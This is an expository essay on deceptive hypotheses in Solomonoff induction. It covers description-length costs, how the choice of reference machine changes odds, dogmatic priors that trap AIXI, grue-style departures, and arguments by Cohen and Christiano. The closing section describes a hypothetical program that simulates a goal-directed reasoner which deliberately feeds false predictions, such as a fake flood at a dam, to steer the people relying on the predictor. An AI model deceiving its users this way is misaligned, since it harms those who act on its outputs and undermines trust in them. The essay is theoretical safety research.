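# Description-length costs of deceptive hypotheses in Solomonoff induction

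## How Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. It uses the symbols seen so far in a sequence to calculate how probable each possible next symbol is. The theory takes every computer program whose output begins with those symbols, gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length, and averages their predictions by those weights. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, places the theory in a line of attempts to turn inductive reasoning into calculation, from Leibniz to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the theory's advocates treat it as an ideal against which to judge methods that computers can run.

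Many programs that reproduce the symbols seen so far (the observation prefix) predict later symbols incorrectly. Suppose the symbols come from a camera. One program simulates the physical world, locates the camera in it and prints what the camera records. This program is the intended hypothesis because it generates the observations by the process that really produces them. Another program prints the same symbols up to some step and different ones afterwards. A deceptive hypothesis is any program that reproduces the observation prefix but later predicts something false. Its departure is the first step at which it predicts differently from the intended hypothesis. A deceptive hypothesis need not be designed to deceive, since the definition includes a program that simply changes its output when a counter runs out.

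Until the two programs' predictions diverge, no observation can distinguish them, so their relative probability depends only on their prior weights, and therefore on how many bits the deception adds to a program or saves. Most of the dispute about such hypotheses concerns constants of this sort, which nobody has computed. Most of the related theorems take only a few lines of arithmetic to prove.

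### Programs and their lengths

All sequences here consist of 0s and 1s. A string y is a prefix of a string x if x begins with y, so 01 is a prefix of 0110. Write l(x) for the number of bits in x. A machine that reads a program bit by bit must detect where the program ends. The usual solution is to allow only programs that are not prefixes of one another, which are called self-delimiting. Bédard (2025) illustrates this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. A reader can split the stream 0111010110 into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110 without looking ahead.

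For any such set of codewords, the quantities 2^(−l) add up to at most 1 (here 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8), a result called Kraft's inequality. If a fair coin flip determines each bit, the sequence starts with a given l-bit program with probability 2^(−l). It cannot start with two different programs in the set, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and 2^(−l) can serve as the program's probability.

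Marking the end of a program takes extra bits. Bédard describes a scheme that puts l(x) zeros and a 1 in front of x, where l(x) is the length of x, for a total of 2l(x) + 1 bits. A more compact scheme encodes only the length of x this way. A 30-bit string takes 61 bits under the first scheme and 39 under the second. The 22-bit difference comes entirely from the encoding, but it changes the weight by a factor of about four million. Any estimate of how many bits a deceptive hypothesis needs is therefore sensitive to the choice of encoding.

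A universal machine is a Turing machine that can simulate every other Turing machine, given a description of it. One universal machine, called U, serves as the reference machine. Some self-delimiting programs make U print a given string x and then halt, and the number of bits in the shortest of them is K(x), the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings of a million coin flips have no program much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. For a hypothesis μ, K(μ) is the complexity of its index in a fixed list of all hypotheses.

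### The universal prior

Predicting an endless sequence calls for a machine that need not halt. A monotone machine reads its input from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and never erases an output bit. With U now a universal machine of this type, the universal prior M is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), over all programs p for which the output of U begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, meaning those with no shorter prefix that already makes U print x. Otherwise, it would count some input sequences more than once. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) equivalently describes M(x) as the probability that U prints a string starting with x when its input consists of fair coin flips. The predicted probability of symbol a after x is M(xa)/M(x).

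M(x0) + M(x1) is slightly less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more. M is therefore a "semimeasure" rather than a proper probability measure. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens the missing probability to the possibility that the universe ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards the shortfall as mainly a formal necessity for a class of hypotheses that contains its own universal mixture. The error bounds below hold despite the shortfall.

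M also has a form without programs in it. Take probabilistic hypotheses instead, each of which assigns a probability ν(x) to every string x, and average them:

M(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where ≈ allows a constant factor that does not depend on x. The sum runs over all semimeasures that some algorithm can approximate from below, and these include every computable probability distribution. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time is one such hypothesis. A program that prints the binary digits of pi is another, with probability 1 on its own sequence and 0 elsewhere. The two forms agree because an input to U can begin with the description of a machine and go on with random bits, which that machine then uses as its source of chance.

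M alone does not determine the weight of a hypothesis. In an example from the discussion under *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, ν is the even mixture of ν₀ and ν₁. A prior that gives one third to each of the three hypotheses leads to exactly the same predictions as a prior that gives one half each to ν₀ and ν₁ and nothing to ν. For a deterministic deceptive hypothesis, the prediction depends on the total weight of all programs that print its sequence. The length of the shortest such program gives only a lower bound on that total.

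### Hypotheses that agree keep their odds

After the string x, Bayes' theorem turns the prior weight w(ν) into w(ν)ν(x)/M(x). When one compares two hypotheses, M(x) cancels:

odds after x = [w(ν₁)/w(ν₂)] × [ν₁(x)/ν₂(x)].

If both hypotheses gave the same probability to every symbol so far, the second factor is 1 and the odds are what they were at the start.

Suppose the intended program is 30 bits long and a deceptive one is 33. Their weights are 2^(−30) and 2^(−33), so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the intended program. These odds stay the same as long as both programs print the same symbols, whether for ten symbols or ten billion. Other programs are eliminated when they print a wrong symbol, which raises the remaining programs' shares of the total weight by the same factor. If only these two remain, their shares are 8/9 and 1/9. At the first symbol where they differ, M then gives the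 true symbol a probability of 8/9, and the deceptive program is permanently eliminated. If the lengths were swapped, M would give the true symbol a probability of only 1/9.

A long record of correct predictions favours the true hypothesis only over hypotheses that have already made a wrong prediction. Similarly, if two hypotheses assign identical probabilities to every symbol in noisy data, the ratio of their weights stays the same however much data comes in.

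The ratio of 8 to 1 also compares only two programs. Eight different 33-bit programs that all depart from the true sequence at the same step, with the same false symbol, have a combined weight of 2^(−30), which makes the odds at that step even. Measuring the full danger would require adding up the weights of all the deceptive programs, and nobody can list them.

### How much error the bounds allow

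Suppose some program of L bits prints the true sequence. It contributes 2^(−L) to M(x) for every prefix x of that sequence, and no other term in the sum is negative. Hence

M(x) ≥ 2^(−L), however long x is.

The main error bound follows almost directly from this property, which is called dominance. Log loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/1024 gives 10 bits. The probabilities that M gives to the successive true symbols multiply to M(x), so their log losses add up to −log₂ M(x), which by dominance is at most L. If a 30-bit program generates the sequence, M's total loss is at most 30 bits, however long the sequence runs.

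M loses more than one bit each time it gives the true symbol less than half the probability, so this can happen at most L times. With L = 30, the true symbol's probability can fall below 1/1024 at most twice, since each such case loses more than 10 bits. Leike bounds the number of errors with a halving argument. When M's most probable symbol turns out wrong, the true symbol had at most half the probability, so M(x) falls by at least half. This can happen at most L times because M(x) cannot fall below 2^(−L). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, instead bound the total probability that a Bayesian mixture places on false next symbols. For weights of 2^(−L), their limit is L ln 2, or about 21 when L is 30.

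The bound limits the total loss but not when the losses occur. A predictor can do almost perfectly for a million steps and then lose 20 bits on the next. The bound also doesn't weight errors by importance, so an error about an idle pixel counts as much as one with serious consequences. This is the bound's weakness against deceptive hypotheses, since a deceptive program may make only one wrong prediction, at a step where a great deal depends on it.

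The bound does not require a true program. Sterkenburg states it in terms of regret, the excess of one predictor's loss over another's. On every finite sequence, the log loss of a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ w, where w is that predictor's initial weight. This holds even for data that no computable process generates. But M is not computable, and no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which it gives probability 1/2 or less. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Computable approximations to M therefore cannot keep the full guarantee.

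For a source that is itself random, the predictor should match the source's probabilities rather than name the next symbol. Let μ be the true distribution, computable and with complexity K(μ). Rathmanner and Hutter give the bound

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x) − μ(a | x))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1),

where x is the string before step t, E is the expectation under μ, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the reference machine and not on μ. The convention matters by a factor of two. The inner sum runs over all possible next symbols, and with a binary alphabet the two squares are equal (apart from the leak), so anyone who counts the error on one symbol only will state half this figure, K(μ) (ln 2)/2.

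The proof uses relative entropy, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with M instead of μ. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) uses dominance to bound the total relative entropy by K(μ) ln 2 + O(1), with logarithms to base e. The total is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the single steps, and the squared error at each step is no larger than the relative entropy at that step, so the total expected squared error has the same bound.

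For example, if K(μ) = 100, the limit is about 69, ignoring the constant. A step where M's probability for a 1 is off by 0.1 contributes 0.02, or 0.01 for each bit value, so M can be that far off on at most about 3,470 steps in expectation. Hutter shows that when even a predictor that knows μ makes infinitely many errors, as with a fair coin, the excess errors of Solomonoff prediction grow only with the square root of the informed predictor's errors. These figures are small relative to an infinite sequence, but less so for someone who wants to rely on the predictor from the first day.

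### The reference machine

Every length so far depends on the choice of U. People usually defend this choice with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K on U and K on V differ by at most c bits for every string. This is because a program for V runs on U when preceded by an interpreter for V, which has a fixed length. Correspondingly, the universal priors of the two machines differ by at most a constant factor, and a bound of L bits on one machine becomes a bound of L + c bits on the other.

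The constant can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two hypotheses. For example, if the intended program is 30 bits long and the deceptive program d is 33 bits long, we can define a machine V that reads one bit first. If that bit is 0, V prints the output of d and stops reading. If it is 1, V runs the rest of the input on U. V is universal because every program p for U still works on V as 1p, which is one bit longer. V's prior gives half its weight to the sequence that d prints and distributes the other half exactly as U's prior does.

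| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the intended program | 30 bits | 31 bits |
| Length of the deceptive program | 33 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds of intended to deceptive | 8 to 1 | 1 to 2^30 |
| Limit on total log loss | 30 bits | 31 bits |

The odds have moved from 8 to 1 in favour of the truth to about a billion to one against it, and they stay there for as long as the observation prefix is shared. The bound, however, has moved by only one bit. Up to the departure, M on V loses at most one bit in total, because d predicts everything correctly and has half the prior from the start. At the departure, if the intended program is the only other survivor, the true symbol gets a probability of about 2^(−30), and M loses some 30 bits in one step. From then on, M on V makes the same predictions as M on U. M on U also loses those 30 bits, but nearly all of them early, while it is still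 learning the sequence. V therefore adds one bit to the total loss and delays almost all of it until the departure.

The choice of machine can also allow more errors. If V requires ten bits before it passes the input to U, ten deceptive programs can depart from the true sequence one after another, and the limit on the loss rises to 40 bits. Leike notes that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines, although in the long run Solomonoff induction succeeds "even for terrible choices of the UTM" (universal Turing machine).

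Sterkenburg adds that the strength of the invariance theorem depends on whether one chooses the machines or the sequence first. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows. But if one fixes the sequence first, one can then choose machines that make the difference arbitrarily large. Deceptive hypotheses fall under this second, unfavourable case, because the question is how much weight two particular programs have at a particular step.

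V looks contrived because its definition contains d. Any description of V on U must include d's 33 bits, the same amount by which the odds between the two programs shifted. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers a rule for excluding such machines, which requires a machine and the reference machine to each have a short interpreter on the other. This limits how much bias a machine can introduce, but the bias is measured relative to the reference machine, which someone also has to choose. The paper also recalls Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines without a reference machine, by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate each other, but no such distribution exists.

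### A bad machine harms an agent more than a predictor

Leike and Hutter's main result concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It weights all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Their construction works for any computable policy π, however foolish. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Then they choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so their odds never change and the punishing environment keeps a share of 1/(1+ε)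 of their combined weight, about 99 per cent for ε = 0.01. Deviating can bring reward only in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε). As long as π's expected value is above ε, AIXI follows π. They call this a dogmatic prior.

The persistence of odds is at work here just as in the case of V, but the outcome is much worse. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it expected, and so the departure of a false program always comes to light. AIXI would have to take the forbidden action to learn that the threat was empty, and the threat is what stops it. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that pays 1 for every correctly predicted bit. With a prior dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. (The trick fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because then no later punishment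 can outweigh a correct answer now.)

AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn still converges to the true value, so it learns to correctly predict the part of the world it sees. However, it lacks exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the finding and suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter are more cautious about exploration in general. BayesExp, one agent they discuss, converges on average to the optimal value, but to get there it must take actions that it rates as very likely harmful or dangerous.

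### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg rejects the claim, which advocates often make, that M provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. If the claim were right, one could answer deceptive hypotheses by saying that they are more complicated than the truth and that M correctly discounts them.

His central point is that Solomonoff prediction converges because M dominates every hypothesis in the mixture, which requires only that each hypothesis have some positive weight. The proof would still hold if programs of 33 bits had more weight than those of 30. The same class of priors also provably arises from mixtures with any computable positive weights, and from universal machines whose random input comes from sources other than a fair coin. Short programs under fair coin flips are therefore only one of several ways to describe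 these priors. And because any probability distribution corresponds to some scheme of description lengths, in which more probable things have shorter descriptions, "simple" may mean little more than "probable on this machine".

The criticism seems right about convergence, since prediction still converges on machine V, where the deceptive program is among the simplest. It has less force against the finite bounds. The description length of the truth limits total log loss, so lengths determine how much a predictor may lose, and the odds at a departure depend only on lengths. Lengths therefore matter for deceptive hypotheses, but only relative to a machine, and the theorems hold equally for U and V. Someone who holds that deceptive hypotheses need longer descriptions needs a separate reason to measure them on U. Sterkenburg allows that good arguments for a most natural machine might exist, but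 he suspects they would look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which a universal prior was meant to make unnecessary.

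## A hypothesis that copies the true rule and departs at a chosen time

The simplest deceptive hypothesis follows the true rule H until step t and then prints something else, with no agent involved. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced this kind of hypothesis in 1955 as the "new riddle of induction", which *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates with the claim "All emeralds are green before January 1, 2030, and then blue afterwards." Every emerald found so far fits this claim exactly as well as it fits the claim that all emeralds are green.

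Goodman argued that whether a claim with a date in it is more complicated depends on the language. Suppose a language has no words for green and blue, but has "grue", meaning green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen", meaning blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Its speakers can say "all emeralds are grue" in four words, but to say that all emeralds are green, they need the longer sentence "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the same example with 2020 as the date. Emeralds stayed green after 2020, which refutes that version but not the one with 2030 or any later date.

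In Solomonoff induction, the reference machine corresponds to the language. Machine V from the previous section, which prints one deceptive sequence after reading a single bit, is in effect a language with a short word for grue. But a machine can have short programs for only a limited number of departure dates. Suppose the program for "green" is L bits long on some machine, which gives it a weight of 2^-L. Hypotheses that depart at different steps predict incompatible sequences, so their weights add up to at most 1, and at most 2^L of them can weigh as much as the program for "green". So on every machine, all but finitely many grue hypotheses weigh less than the rule they copy.

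This answers Goodman for the distant future, but not for any particular date that someone might care about. With L = 30, a machine could still favour a billion dates. Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that the choice of machine, though irrelevant asymptotically, "seriously hinders applications to 'small' problems". As a remedy, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, suggests putting our whole scientific knowledge before the data, so that the predictor works on a long sequence and depends less on the machine. This helps against accidents of notation but does little against a program that copies, which can also reproduce the scientific record and depart afterwards.

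### The price of a departure time

To build a copy-then-depart program, take the shortest program for H, the shortest self-delimiting program for the number t, and a fixed piece of code that runs H's program, counts the symbols and prints a wrong one at step t. If the fixed code is c bits long, then

K(H with a departure at t) ≤ K(H) + K(t) + c.

The extra description length is at most K(t) + c for any H. Departing from a loop that prints 1s adds no less length than departing from a simulation of the physical world, at least with this construction.

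Hutter gives an upper bound of log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits, plus a constant, on the description length of t itself. The first term covers the binary digits of t, and the second covers marking where they end. For t = 1,037,491, which has no obvious pattern, the formula gives 20.0 + 8.6 = 28.6 bits. The slightly larger number 1,048,576 equals 2^20, so a program can store the exponent and compute the power. The formula gives 4.3 + 4.2 = 8.5 bits for the exponent 20, and the instruction to raise 2 to a power adds another constant. Leaving the constants aside, 1,048,576 takes 20 fewer bits to describe, so a departure at that step has about a million times the weight of one at 1,037,491. With weights set by the formula, it also has about one and a half times the combined weight of departures at all the half a million steps from 2^19 up to 2^20.

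Few departure times have such short programs. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^k numbers have a program of k bits or fewer. So at most 1,024 departure times need 10 bits or fewer, which is 0.1 per cent of the first million steps and about a millionth of the first billion. At least about 87 per cent of the first million steps need 18 bits or more.

A step takes few bits to specify whenever a short program computes its number. This is true of powers of two, and also of numbers like 832,040, the 30th Fibonacci number. The true sequence can also mark a step, such as the end of the first run of twenty 1s. In a sequence that looks like coin flips, such a run takes about two million steps to appear on average. The number of that step may show no pattern, but a program that already contains H needs only a few more bits to find it.

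### Where M is least sure

Since a copy-then-depart program exists for every step, M always leaves some probability for a wrong symbol. Hutter proved limits on this probability from both sides. Let x₁…xₙ be the true symbols up to step n, and let a be any symbol other than xₙ. Then

c₁ · 2^(−K(n)) ≤ M(a | x₁…xₙ₋₁) ≤ c₂ · 2^(2Km(x₁…xₙ) − K(n)).

Km(x) is the length of the shortest program, halting or not, whose output begins with x. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the reference machine but not on n or the sequence. The inequalities hold for every n and every string, but the upper bound is informative only when Km is small compared with K(n). Nobody has calculated the constants. Hutter asks only that such constants be "of reasonable size", and gives 2^500 as an example of an unreasonable one.

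The lower limit comes from copying every program p that prints the first n − 1 symbols. Each copy contains p and a description of n, runs p until it has printed those symbols, and then prints a. The copy's weight is p's weight times 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Summed over all p, the copies therefore have that fraction of the total weight M gives to the first n − 1 symbols. The lower limit holds even for a sequence of coin flips, because the proof doesn't depend on there being a true program.

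For the upper limit, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, take the true program p and a program q whose output first differs from p's at step n. Running both programs and counting symbols up to the first disagreement gives n. So p, q and a fixed piece of code together describe n, and q must have at least K(n) − l(p) − c bits, where c is a constant. Hutter's exponent contains 2Km because the proof loses l(p) bits in this step and again when it divides by M(x₁…xₙ₋₁), which may be as small as about 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾.

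The allowance of l(p) bits is needed in some cases. Suppose the true sequence is 1s up to a step t that has no short description, and 0s afterwards. The program that prints 1s forever departs from this sequence at step t, and it is shorter than the true program by roughly K(t) bits because it doesn't have to specify t.

For the sequence 1111…, whose program is very short, the two limits agree up to a constant factor. After n ones, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), which is highest at the steps with the shortest descriptions. For more complicated sequences, the upper limit is weak. If the true program has 30 bits, the limit is 2^(60 − K(n)), which is below 1 only where K(n) exceeds 60 bits. By the formula above, this doesn't happen before about step 2^49, or 560 trillion. A program for the physical world surely needs more than 30 bits, so for a camera feed the upper limit allows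 any error at any step within anyone's lifetime.

Hutter calls the steps with short descriptions "magic numbers". If the sequence records sunrises, M gives a failure a higher probability on day 2^20, which comes after some 2,900 years, than on a comparable random day. He admits that this looks odd but does not find it completely absurd. People anticipated software failures on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two. M's probabilities for a 0 also add up to a finite total over all steps, so the spikes cannot be both high and frequent. And someone who does not know when the sequence began has to average over its possible lengths, which smooths the spikes out. This averaging applies to ravens and sunrises, where nobody knows the exact count, but not to a predictor that has received every symbol from one camera since it was switched on.

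### The departures still to come

Let D(t) be the total weight of the programs that have matched every symbol through step t but will print a false one later. Each program that departs from the true rule does so for the first time at exactly one step, so the weights for all departure steps add up to at most 1. D(t) is the sum of the weights for steps after t, so it tends to zero. The probability that M assigns to the true rule continuing forever therefore tends to 1.

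Under some standard methods, no amount of evidence can confirm that a rule will always hold. After n black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule of succession gives probability 1/(n+2) to the next raven not being black. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows that, because these probabilities add up to infinity, the claim that an endless series of ravens will all be black always has probability zero. Giving "always black" half of the prior weight solves this problem. The probability that an exception ever appears is then 1/(n+2), or about 1 per cent after 100 black ravens.

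M's doubt, D(t), declines far more slowly than that. Leike and Hutter prove that D(t) is at least a constant times 2^(−m(t)), where m(t) is the smallest K(n) among all n from t onwards. A very distant step can have an extremely short description. For example, a tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below it, equals 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits. A program that departs at that step adds little more to the true rule than the number 5 and the instruction to build a tower. It will agree with the truth throughout any record that people could ever collect, and D(t) cannot fall below the program's weight during that time. Programs that depart at taller towers are hardly longer. D(t) eventually stays above any computable rate that falls steadily to zero.

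The waiting times belong to the same family as the "busy beaver" numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced and which grow faster than any computable function. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, compares two versions. The first is the point after which each number has an a priori probability below 2^(−n), and the second is the point after which all the remaining numbers together have a probability below 2^(−n). *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) considers the second more natural, and it is also the relevant one here because D(t) includes every later departure. There is an observation time after which the remaining departures weigh less than a millionth, or any other positive threshold, but no algorithm can compute such a time for every threshold.

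This does not contradict the small total error from the previous section. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* notes that M converges rapidly in the cumulative sense but still predicts poorly at occasional steps that have a simple description. It also considers whether the lower bound might be an artefact of the probability M loses to programs that stop printing. Normalising M divides this missing probability among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. The paper conjectures that the same lower bound would still hold after normalisation, and Leike and Hutter later proved this for computable sequences.

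### Black ravens that count against the rule

Leike and Hutter developed these estimates while studying Nicod's criterion, which many philosophers have found plausible. Under this criterion, seeing a black raven always makes it more probable that all ravens are black. Solomonoff induction violates the criterion, partly because of copy-then-depart programs.

Their first example uses a specially constructed prior. It gives 1/2 to an endless series of things that are neither black nor ravens, 1/4 to an endless series of black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. A small remainder ε goes to M, which makes the mixture universal. The rule that all ravens are black starts with a probability of at least 75 per cent. If the first observation is a black raven, it eliminates the hypothesis with weight 1/2, under which the rule holds, and leaves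 the other two nearly equal. With ε = 0.01, the probability of the rule falls to at most 53 per cent. The third hypothesis copies the second until it departs at step 2, so both predict the first black raven and both gain weight when it is observed.

The effect does not depend on this contrived prior. Suppose a computable sequence contains no non-black ravens and infinitely many entries that are not black ravens. On every universal machine, there is then a step t at which seeing a black raven instead of the true symbol would have lowered the probability M assigns to the rule. By then M assigns almost all of its weight to the true sequence, so a different symbol eliminates programs holding almost all the weight. The remaining programs copy the true sequence and depart from it at exactly step t. They all need bits to specify the same t, and printing a non-black raven next takes only a constant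 number of extra bits, so a fixed share of them does so.

Leike and Hutter also show that the probability M assigns to the rule falls infinitely often on the true sequence itself, in this case because some programs fall silent. A silent program never prints a non-black raven, so it counts as supporting the rule, and eliminating it lowers that probability. Falling silent at a given step can also take a much shorter program than printing a false symbol there. The program in their proof starts at some simple step n. Before printing each further symbol, it searches for a description of the current step number t that is shorter than log₂ t bits, and it prints the symbol only once it finds one. At the first step without such a description, the search runs forever, so the program falls silent there even though it stores only n. A program that prints a wrong symbol at that step cannot use this method,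 because it would have to determine that the search will never end.

Normalising M removes the contribution of the silent programs, and on a computable sequence the belief then falls only finitely many times. The proofs do not apply to random data. If each symbol is drawn uniformly at random from the three permitted ones, the competing terms shrink at the same rate, and whether the belief rises or falls depends on the machine or on which symbols are drawn.

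Leike and Hutter conclude that the criterion is wrong and that Solomonoff induction is right to violate it. An example from the statistician I. J. Good, which Leike also uses, illustrates why. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the rule is false, so drawing one is evidence against the rule.

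### How many departures the log loss allows

The log-loss bound limits how often departures can do serious damage. Since M loses at most L bits in total when predicting the output of an L-bit program, at most L/d departures can reduce its probability for the true symbol to 2^(−d) or less. For d = 1, *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that a predictor can reach such a limit. With N equally weighted hypotheses and a deterministic truth, the predictor makes at most log₂ N wrong guesses, and for some classes of hypotheses it makes that many.

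Let L = 300 and d = 20. Then M can give the true symbol a probability of one in a million or less at most 15 times. If the sequence produces one symbol per second for a hundred years, that is at most 15 errors in about 3.2 billion symbols, or one in 210 million.

But the 15 errors can come at any time. For any 15 steps, a prior can give weight 1 − 2^(−20) to a first group of programs that departs from the true rule at the first step. A second group gets the same fraction of the remaining weight and departs at the second step, and so on. After 15 groups, the remaining weight of 2^(−300) goes to the true program. A Bayesian predictor with this prior loses exactly 20 bits at each of the 15 steps. If each step takes one second, the errors could fill 15 consecutive seconds after 80 years without an error, and those seconds could contain the only readings that anyone acted on.

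Observations can tighten the limit. Hutter gives a bound on the expected error after step n that replaces the full complexity of the truth with its complexity given the data so far, plus K(n). His example is a sequence that repeats a million-bit image. The general bound allows up to a million errors, but after the first image, the bound on future errors allows only a handful, because that image already contains nearly all the information in the sequence.

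The groups in the example have far more weight than the true program, but an ordinary copy-then-depart program has less, because it contains the true program and must also encode t. For a single deceptive program to lower the true symbol's probability to 2^(−20), it must be about 20 bits shorter than the true program, even including the bits that encode its departure. It must therefore save about 28.5 bits elsewhere if it departs at step 2^20, or about 48.6 bits if it departs at step 1,037,491, plus constants. The saving can come only from a shorter way to reproduce the observation prefix.

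### Does a deceiver contain a shorter honest program?

Michael Cohen, a researcher in AI safety, has argued that such savings are unlikely. A deceptive program has to compute the truth to imitate it, and it also has to determine when and how to depart from it. The subroutine that computes the truth should be simpler on its own than the whole program, so every deceptive program would contain a shorter honest one.

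The argument works for the programs in this section, because deleting the description of t and the code that counts the symbols leaves H, which is shorter by all the bits needed to encode the departure.

But a part is not always simpler than the whole. A very short program can print all binary strings in order of length, and nearly all of those strings are far more complex than the program. Another short program can run every possible program, so it has subroutines of every complexity. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection to Cohen, using the example of a program that runs another program and then runs the output as a program. The computation of the truth may appear only while the deceptive program is running, so there may be no section of its code to extract. An honest program can still run the deceptive program and print the right intermediate result, but it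 then also needs instructions for finding that result.

Suppose the deceptive program has l bits, removing its departure rule saves s bits, and the instructions for extracting the truth take e bits. Then there is an honest program of at most

l − s + e bits,

plus a constant. Cohen's argument succeeds when e is smaller than s. Say that l = 400 and s = 29, the price of a patternless step near one million. If the truth is easy to find and e = 5, the honest program has 376 bits and outweighs the deceptive one by 2^24, or about 17 million to 1. If the truth is one intermediate result among 2^40, with nothing to distinguish it, then e is about 40. The honest program has 411 bits, and the deceptive one outweighs it by 2,048 to 1. There may of course be a shorter honest program that has nothing to do with the deceptive one. The argument just no longer guarantees it.

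A defender of Cohen could reply that the deceptive program must already contain a way to output the truth, because it prints true symbols until the departure. Making it honest would then only require disabling the switch. This is a good reply when the switch is separate, as in "if the step is t, print the wrong symbol". But if the departure results from the same computation that chose all the earlier symbols, one has to specify a change to that computation that would keep it honest, which also takes bits.

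The argument also assumes that the deceptive program computes the true sequence. A program that matches this sequence only until step t is not ruled out before then, and it may be shorter than one that computes the whole sequence. For example, if the true sequence changes from 1s to 0s at step t, a program that prints 1s forever has no subroutine to extract that computes the true sequence.

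## A program that searches for the observation sequence it will imitate

A copy-then-depart program is longer than the program it copies, because it contains that program plus extra bits for the departure. A deceptive hypothesis could avoid this handicap by working out which sequence to copy as it runs, rather than storing a description of the true sequence. Christiano has argued that M contains programs that do this by simulating a reasoner with goals, known as a consequentialist. The reasoner looks for sequences that someone is using M to predict, because a false prediction there might change what that person does. It deceives deliberately, unlike a program that changes its output when a counter runs out.

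### Two strings with the same beginning

The argument's only premise is that, for some strings, it is easier to specify a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string than to specify the string's intended generator. The conclusion is that the program containing the reasoner dominates the prior probability of those strings.

Suppose a water authority uses M to predict the readings of a gauge at a dam, and opens the sluices when M predicts a flood. Let S be the sequence of readings that the gauge will produce. Let S′ be a sequence that matches S until a particular night and then indicates a flood that never happens.

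The intended generator of S simulates the physical world and reads off the gauge. S′ has no such source. A program without a reasoner would have to copy S, store the step at which to depart from it, and store every detail of the invented flood that no simple rule produces. A program with a reasoner does not need to store those details, because the reasoner derives them from its goal by calculating which false readings would make the authority open the sluices. If the details come to 100 bits, this program can be 100 bits longer than the intended program for S and still be the shortest program for S′. The reasoner saves bits only if it and its goal take fewer bits to describe than the material they replace.

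The premise is only about "some strings", and nobody has written down a reasoner, a goal and a prefix for which it holds. The argument for it is indirect, namely that there are so many programs and strings that it would be surprising if none qualified.

### What the reasoner does

The program encodes a reasoner and a goal. The reasoner simulates possible worlds one after another, looking for inhabitants who feed observations into a predictor that uses M and act on its predictions. It lists the observation prefixes after which a changed prediction would serve its goal. Additional bits in the program form an index that selects one entry from the list. The program prints that prefix, continues with true symbols for as long as this serves the goal, and then departs from the true sequence.

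The amount of computation is absurd, but it doesn't lower the program's weight, because M weights programs by length alone. The reasoner could simulate A(A(10)) starting states for A(A(10)) steps each, where A is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. Writing down that limit takes very few bits. (A prior that also penalised running time would make the effect much weaker, and might remove it.)

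A copy-then-depart program needs about 28.6 bits, plus a constant, to depart at step 1,037,491, a number with no pattern that would shorten its description. The search program doesn't have to store this number, because the reasoner can calculate the step at which a false prediction would benefit it most. Noise in the gauge's readings doesn't affect the comparison, because the reasoner can assign the noise the same probabilities as the intended program does.

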